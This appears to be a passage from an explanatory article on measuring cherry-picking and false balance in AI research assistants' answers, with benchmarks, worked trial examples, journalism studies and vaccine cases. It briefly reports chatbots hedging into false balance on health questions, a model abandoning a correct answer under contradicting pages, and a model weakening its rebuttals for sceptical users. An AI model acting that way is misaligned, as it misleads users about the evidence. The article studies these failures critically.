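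Listing more of the right studies did not reliably lead to the right conclusion. With a weaker keyword search, DeepSeek-V4-Pro listed fewer of the included articles (45.4%) but matched more of the conclusions (59.3%). Each question is worth 1.2 percentage points, so some of the difference is noise. Still, an audit that measured only the studies listed or only the conclusions could easily give the wrong impression of a system. Gumus's agents found few of the studies but usually got the direction right because they could read the review.

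Outside meta-analysis, agents find even fewer of the papers experts consider relevant. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents retrieved 20.9% of the papers experts had cited. Three newer agents reached at most 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers, which made their lists less precise.

### Three answers to the same question

The twelve trials show how far these measures can disagree. Suppose a systematic review of all twelve concludes that the drug does not work, and three assistants give these answers:

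- Answer A: "The drug works." It cites the three favourable trials.
- Answer B: "Some trials found a benefit and others did not." It cites two of each.
- Answer C: "The drug probably does not work. Three of twelve trials found a benefit." It cites the review.

The scores below are calculated from the definitions, assuming that each cited paper supports its sentence. The last row, a simple measure of balance, compares the share of favourable trials among those the answer reports with the true share, 25%.

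| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall and precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConflictScore ratio, all twelve trials (0 is best) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Sides covered | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Trials cited | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Same conclusion as the review | No | No | Yes |
| Error in the share of favourable trials | 75 points | 25 points | 0 points |

Answer C is the most useful, but only the last two measures rank it first without a tie. ConflictScore gives the vague answer B a better score than C because three trials contradict C's first sentence. Counting cited trials puts C last, even though C cites a review that covers all the trials. An auditor can avoid that mistake by also counting studies that an answer reports through a review.

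The last measure can be calculated only if the true share is known, which in practice requires a complete pool with a stance for every study. If an agent has opened only part of the pool, the correction for biased searching by Xiao's team can estimate the average stance of the unopened studies.

### What counts as the evidence, and who judges it

Each method can detect only the omissions that its reference material reveals, and the methods differ in how they handle weak or repeated studies.

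| Method | What it treats as the full evidence | Quality and duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall and precision | The cited passages | Ignores quality and allows redundant citations |
| ConflictScore | The retrieved documents | Counts every document equally, including copies |
| DeepResearch Bench II | Facts in an expert's article | Relies on the expert's selection |
| DRBench Pro | Linked Wikipedia articles | Removes duplicate links but does not grade the evidence |
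| Perspective coverage | Opinions of the people surveyed | Merges similar views and can weight them by popularity |
| MetaSyn | Articles that a review included | Uses the reviewers' rules but counts articles, not studies |

Counting every source equally can distort a score badly. If nine websites each copy a report of one favourable trial, the ConflictScore ratio for "the drug works" falls from 0.75 to 9/21, or 0.43, although the copies add no new evidence. Equal counting also leaves out the size of each trial. If the three favourable trials had 1,000 participants each and the nine unfavourable ones had 100 each, weighting by participants would lower the ratio from 0.75 to 900/3,900, or 0.23, and the drug would look much more promising.

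Liu and colleagues accept that their method needs some weighting for reliability. In one failure, a model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are banned, then changed its answer after several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it. In a quick trial, they had a model rate the documents' trustworthiness first, but accuracy on TruthfulQA rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

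Systematic reviewers weight studies by hand. Polzak and colleagues used these weights to build the MedEvidence benchmark, keeping a question only if the studies with usable data carried at least 75% of the weight in the review's analysis. They also recorded how certain the reviewers were, and found that models agreed with reviews more often as certainty rose. A single average would hide this, so a benchmark based on reviews should report results separately for strong and weak evidence.

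Reviews are also imperfect references. A review can miss studies, and new trials may appear after its search ends. MetaSyn's lists have further gaps because, on average, its builders could match only about two-thirds of the titles listed for a test review to PubMed, a database of medical research. One trial may also produce several articles, so a system that finds all of them gets more credit than one that finds only the main report.

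Nearly all these methods use a language model as the judge, and its reliability depends on the question it has to answer. DRBench Pro compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts with human-reviewed labels on 3,695 checklist judgements. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge scored 0.89 when it only had to decide whether the report covered a point, and 0.81 when it could also answer "partially". In MetaSyn, the judge's labels for a conclusion's direction had a rank correlation of 0.82 with human assessments, the highest of any measure of the written reports. The LongCat team warns that a model can give the same text a different verdict when it judges it again.

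A judge can rank systems well and still be poor at assessing a single answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how well each participant would feel represented. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, hardly better than the 0.70 they got by averaging the same person's ratings of the other models. But many of these errors cancelled out over hundreds of ratings, and the resulting model scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. A developer could use such a judge to choose between two models, but a reader could not rely on it to tell whether a single answer had left out a particular view.

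## When does adding the other side become false balance?

Adding the other side becomes false balance when an answer gives it more weight than its evidence deserves. Cherry-picking is the opposite error, in which an answer gives counter-evidence too little weight, and often none. An assistant that tries to avoid one error can easily make the other. Including both sides is not enough, because readers also need to know how much weight each side deserves.

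### Four summaries of twelve trials

The drug with three favourable and nine unfavourable trials shows how much the weights matter. The table gives the probability that the drug works, as calculated by a reader who assumes each summary includes every trial. The starting odds and the strength of each trial are the same as before.

| Summary | Favourable trials shown | Unfavourable trials shown | Probability that the drug works |
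|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable side only | 3 | 0 | 98.5% |
| Equal sides | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Proportionate sample | 1 | 3 | 6% |
| Unfavourable side only | 0 | 9 | 0.0004% |
| Full record | 3 | 9 | 0.02% |

The equal summary leaves the reader thinking there is a 50% chance that the drug works, as if nobody had ever tested it. The proportionate sample correctly suggests that the drug probably doesn't work, but it understates the evidence against the drug because it includes only four of the twelve trials. Writing "three of twelve trials found a benefit" would solve that problem.

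The fourth summary is as one-sided as the first, but its reader reaches a conclusion very close to the one the full record supports. When the evidence is this lopsided, leaving out the minority results distorts the reader's conclusion less than giving both sides equal space. Still, a reader who never hears of the three favourable trials can't ask whether they were better than the other nine. If the trials had split six to six, equal space would have been right.

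### Why counting studies isn't enough

Matching the proportions works only if every study deserves the same weight. The example assumes that each trial would detect a working drug 80% of the time. Suppose instead that all twelve trials were small, and that each had a 25% chance of showing a clear benefit if the drug works and a 2.5% chance of showing one by luck if it doesn't. If the drug works, on average three of the trials would show a clear benefit and nine would show no clear difference.

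A favourable result now multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.025 = 10, and an unfavourable one by 0.75/0.975 ≈ 0.77. For the full record:

odds = 10³ × (0.75/0.975)⁹ ≈ 94, so probability ≈ 99%.

The same three-to-nine split now strongly supports the drug. "Nine of twelve trials found no clear benefit" would be accurate, proportionate and misleading.

A trial's quality can also change how much it counts. If patients knew whether they were taking the drug, even a useless one might look good 70% of the time. A favourable trial would then multiply the odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, instead of 4. Copied reports of one trial also distort a count, as they did for ConflictScore. Similarly, nine specialists who have all relied on one trial are not nine separate pieces of evidence.

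A proportionate answer therefore needs weights as well as counts, and a good systematic review can supply them.

### Balance in newspapers

Most research on false balance concerns journalism, where reporters often quote someone from each side because they lack the time or expertise to check who is right. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They sampled 636 of 3,543 news stories and classified the 340 that dealt with whether humans were contributing to it.

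| How the story treated human contributions to warming | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 53% |
| Presented both but emphasised the human contribution | 35% |
| Presented both but emphasised doubts about it | 6% |
| Presented only the human contribution | 6% |

In every year from 1990 on, Boykoff and Boykoff found a statistically significant difference between this coverage and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. They judged the 35% of stories that mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution to be closest to the science, so their standard did not require newspapers to ignore sceptics. *Journalistic Balancing Act?*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, nevertheless accused them of making a case for censorship.

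A better objection concerns the paper's other measure, which covered what to do about warming. It treated equal attention to mandatory and voluntary measures as a departure from the scientific consensus, but how much to spend on preventing warming depends on values as well as science. The blog Inkstain (2008) criticised the paper for mixing up questions of science and values, while accepting that it had found real problems in how journalists described the science. Inkstain's *The Media and Climate Change* (2005) cited surveys in which the US public already accepted that greenhouse gases were changing the climate. If so, balanced coverage may have done less harm than the paper suggested.

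Counting articles cannot show what readers took from them. Koehler (2016) tested readers' impressions directly in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* In the main experiment, 393 people each saw one statement about economics and the exact percentages of economists on a panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The panel largely agreed on two of the four statements. For example, 93% accepted that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided on the other two, including one about the minimum wage.

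Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the statements with strong agreement, these readers thought the economists agreed less than the other participants did, and were less likely to say there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. They distorted readers' judgement of the high-agreement statements even though the true percentages were on the same screen.

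The order of the comments had no clear effect on how much agreement readers saw, but it did affect their views on policy. On average, readers who saw the agreeing economist first rated whether there was enough agreement to act at 3.25 out of 5, compared with 2.87 for those who saw the dissenter first.

Koehler found a similar but modest effect in three experiments with film reviews. Everyone saw how many critics had liked or disliked each film, and some also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews. In the first experiment, people who read the excerpts guessed an average score of 88 out of 100 for the good films and 54 for the mediocre ones, compared with 90 and 55 among those who didn't. The effect was larger when participants had to rate each excerpt, which made them pay attention to it. Quotations in an article may therefore have more influence than they did in these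 tests, because readers may notice them more than they notice a percentage.

One likely explanation is that people don't discount a comment enough for how it was chosen. The dissenting economist appeared only because the study's design called for one from each side. But Koehler tested films and economics, and did not examine people with strong views on a subject such as climate change. Koehler also cites earlier experiments with mixed results. In one, conflicting news articles made people more uncertain about one issue and less uncertain about another.

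### Does stating the weight of the evidence help?

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist finds out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tells the audience, while still mentioning other views. Koehler notes that the BBC's governing body and the US broadcaster NPR both recommended versions of this.

Emphasising the expert consensus seems to help somewhat. Imundo and Rapp (2021) ran three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views made people think that experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside them and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But when participants then read a statement emphasising the broad expert consensus, they gave the contrarians less weight, according to Northwestern University, where Rapp works.

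Showing more people on the better-supported side did not reduce the influence of science denial. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, ran three experiments with 887 participants, mostly students at German universities. Participants read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which the vaccine was attacked by deniers and defended by supporters of the science. The panel had either three defenders and three deniers or five defenders and one denier.

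The discussion reduced participants' willingness to get the vaccine, and the five-to-one panel did not reliably protect against this, even in the third experiment, where every guest spoke. At least 80% of participants in the later experiments correctly recalled how many defenders there were, so inattention doesn't explain the result. The researchers kept the total number of arguments the same, so they did not test whether more arguments would have helped.

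A short warning about false balance before the discussion reduced the damage slightly on most measures. A direct rebuttal of the denier's claims had a considerably larger effect. This fits six earlier experiments, reported in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019), in which leaving a denier unanswered reduced support for vaccination and similar behaviour. An AI answer that mentions an unsupported claim should therefore explain what is wrong with it. Surrounding the claim with five sentences for the other side may not be enough, even though the answer would count as well weighted on a measure that only counts sentences.

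Telling people about a consensus doesn't always persuade them. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a critical reanalysis of one well-known study, cites experiments in which such messages failed to change beliefs about climate change or support for policies to limit it. It is not a review of all the research on the question. The findings are compatible, because someone can learn that most experts agree and still not believe them.

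### Who should do the weighing?

One view is that an assistant should present all serious positions and let readers judge. The best argument for this is that the assistant may be wrong, and a reader who sees every position has a chance to notice. Readers also have different values, and nobody has to trust a company's opinion of which side is right. This approach works well when the disagreement is mainly about values, as with a ban on bottled water.

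But most readers cannot weigh twelve trials for themselves, and participants in Koehler's experiments misjudged expert opinion even when they had the exact figures. Deciding which positions are "serious" also requires the assistant to judge the evidence, and the reader doesn't see that judgement.

Another view is that an assistant should give each side space in proportion to the evidence or expert opinion behind it. Specialists have usually read far more of the research than the reader has, so following them should lead to the right answer more often than treating all claims alike.

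The main objection is that the consensus can be wrong. For much of the twentieth century, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren presented evidence that a bacterium was a major cause, and they turned out to be right. An assistant that weighted views by how many doctors held them would have given their work almost no space at first, while one that examined the evidence might have given it much more. Weighting by evidence is better than weighting by consensus when the two differ, but it is harder for an assistant to do correctly.

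Weighting also gives power to whoever sets the weights. In late 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism to say that studies "have not ruled out" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) calls this suggestion false and notes a decades-long scientific consensus that vaccines do not cause autism.

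CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes a study in *Science* that tested the effect on 2,989 US adults. Some read the old text, some the new text and some neither. Those who read the new text judged vaccines to be riskier and were less inclined to get the recommended ones, whatever their politics. They also trusted the CDC less. An assistant that gave official agencies the most weight would have changed its answer when the page changed, even though the research had not.

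A third approach is to state a conclusion and disclose the best evidence against it. The reader gets a usable answer and learns where it might be wrong. In the twelve-trial example, the assistant could write, "The drug probably does not work. Three of twelve trials found a benefit, but all three were small." If the reader later finds a large favourable trial, they will know the answer needs revising.

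The assistant still has to choose the conclusion under this approach, so the problem of who sets the weights remains. It could also disclose a weak objection and leave out a strong one. The experiments on climate change suggest that even a brief dissenting view can make experts seem more divided. Explaining how much the contrary evidence matters should reduce that risk, though no experiment described here tested this exact format in an AI answer.

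For factual questions, this last approach seems the best of the three, provided the assistant explains how it decided how much weight to give each side. This gives readers something to check, which a bare proportion does not. The approach works poorly for questions of value, where stating a conclusion would push the assistant's preference. Many questions have both factual and value parts, and an assistant can separate them. For example, it can conclude that human activity is warming the climate, then describe the main positions on how quickly governments should act and who should pay.

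### False balance in chatbots' answers

Chatbots sometimes give false balance on health questions. Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of chatbots in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI ten questions on each of five topics in February 2025, and two experts rated the answers. The experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. eWeek's *Grok Had Highest Share of ‘Highly Problematic’ Health Answers* quotes the researchers' criticism of "hedging language that provided false balance" between scientific and unscientific claims.

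The combined figure of 49.6% also includes inaccurate or incomplete answers, so it is not a rate of false balance. It doesn't describe everyday use either, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions to strain the chatbots (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and the products have changed a great deal since.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worse on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, according to Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026). This may be because vaccine myths, like famous conspiracy theories, have attracted more published rebuttals. The evidence on nutrition and exercise is also less settled, so it may be harder to judge how much balance is right.

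Other tests support the good results on vaccines. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on eleven common myths. All three rejected every myth, even when the user seemed to believe it. But their replies to believers were more complex and harder to read, which could make a correct rebuttal less useful to the people who need it most. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination in March 2026. The share of correct answers ranged from 86% for ChatGPT to 98% for Gemini. This format can't reveal false balance, however, because it gives the chatbot no room to hedge.

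A sceptical user might push a model towards false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models on climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's stated views, from neutral to strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 single replies.

None of the models responded with false balance. On climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used about three times as many phrases asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen2.5-7B also asserted the consensus more, but in a softer tone, and Mistral-7B hardly changed. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's replies and rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the change was not only in vocabulary.

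Vaccine myths were an exception. Llama used fewer phrases asserting the consensus when it answered a sceptical user, which Cheon interprets as a weaker rebuttal. The drop was small (0.05, compared with a rise of 0.13 for climate myths), and it does not mean that Llama accepted the myths. Qwen's answers on vaccines did not weaken overall in this way.

The results from longer conversations were less reassuring. Over five increasingly sceptical messages about climate change, Llama stated established facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly. Cheon used a modest number of questions for this part, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Still, a test with one message and one reply could miss a model gradually becoming less firm about the facts.

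These studies suggest that models seldom give false balance on the best-known scientific myths. The risk seems greater on obscure health claims, where a model has less information to draw on, but nobody has measured the rate separately for answers that cite sources.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's rules are closest to the view that readers should judge for themselves. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reported in 2025 that the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, includes a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI has summarised the aim as helping users make their own decisions without "steering users with an agenda". Users and developers can override most of the guidelines, so someone preparing for a debate can still ask for only one side.

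OpenAI's test for political bias comes nearer to defining cherry-picking. Among other faults, it checks for "asymmetric coverage", which OpenAI defines as emphasising one perspective or omitting others. The definition applies only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user has not asked for a single side.

Both conditions are sensible. A one-sided answer is fine when the user asks for one, and a model does not have to treat a baseless claim as an alternative view. But whoever applies the rule still has to decide which views are "legitimate", which is the hardest part. If they set the standard too low, the model will give false balance, and if they set it too high, it will omit serious dissent. The definition also fits politics better than science, because the material omitted from a medical answer may be a trial result or a side effect rather than a "perspective".

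### "Should we all get vaccinated?"

Perplexity answered the vaccination question without naming any exceptions. Liu and colleagues preferred a version that made the same general recommendation but named exceptions, including severe allergies and pregnancy. The example shows how an assistant might tell a genuine exception from unsupported dissent.

An answer to whether all of us should be vaccinated needs to include exceptions. Someone who has had a severe allergic reaction to an ingredient in a vaccine should not simply follow advice meant for everyone. This exception is specific, and doctors can say whom it covers and why. If anything, it strengthens the case for vaccinating other people, because those who cannot have a vaccine depend partly on the protection of the people around them.

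A caveat that is too broad can mislead as badly as a missing one, and the improved answer's exception for pregnancy was too broad. Doctors avoid live vaccines, such as the one for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), during pregnancy, but commonly recommend those against flu and whooping cough. A pregnant reader who saw pregnancy listed as an exception might wrongly refuse all of them.

Suppose one of the retrieved documents had been the revised CDC page. The assistant could have added that studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. This would have reported an official source accurately, but it would still have been false balance. No study can prove that a risk is exactly zero, so "not ruled out" would apply equally to a perfectly safe vaccine. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, made a similar point to CBS News, adding that a "mountain of studies"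 had exonerated vaccines.

ConflictScore counts every document equally, so it cannot distinguish between these two additions. A sentence about autism that matched the CDC page could lower the measured conflict just as a sentence about allergies would. Filtering for trustworthy sources might not help, because the CDC page could well pass the filter. The assistant has to check the studies behind a statement as well as who published it.

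An assistant answering a question about the MMR vaccine doesn't need to bring up autism unless the user does. If the user mentions it, the assistant should say that large studies have looked for a link and not found one. By April 2025, 63% of US adults had heard the claim that MMR vaccines have been proven to cause autism, according to KFF, and many people remain unsure whether it is true.

Some people accept all this evidence and still object to compulsory vaccination because they think the choice should be personal. That is a disagreement about values and has no bearing on whether vaccines are safe, but an answer about vaccine mandates should describe it fairly.

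A good reply to the original question could be short: "Nearly everyone should have the vaccines recommended for their age and health. A few people should avoid or delay particular ones, for example after a severe allergic reaction to an ingredient. Live vaccines such as MMR are unsuitable during pregnancy, but doctors recommend some non-live vaccines then." It could add that severe reactions are very rare. If the assistant instead spent half its answer on allergic reactions, a reader could conclude that the risks of vaccination nearly match the benefits, even if every sentence were true.
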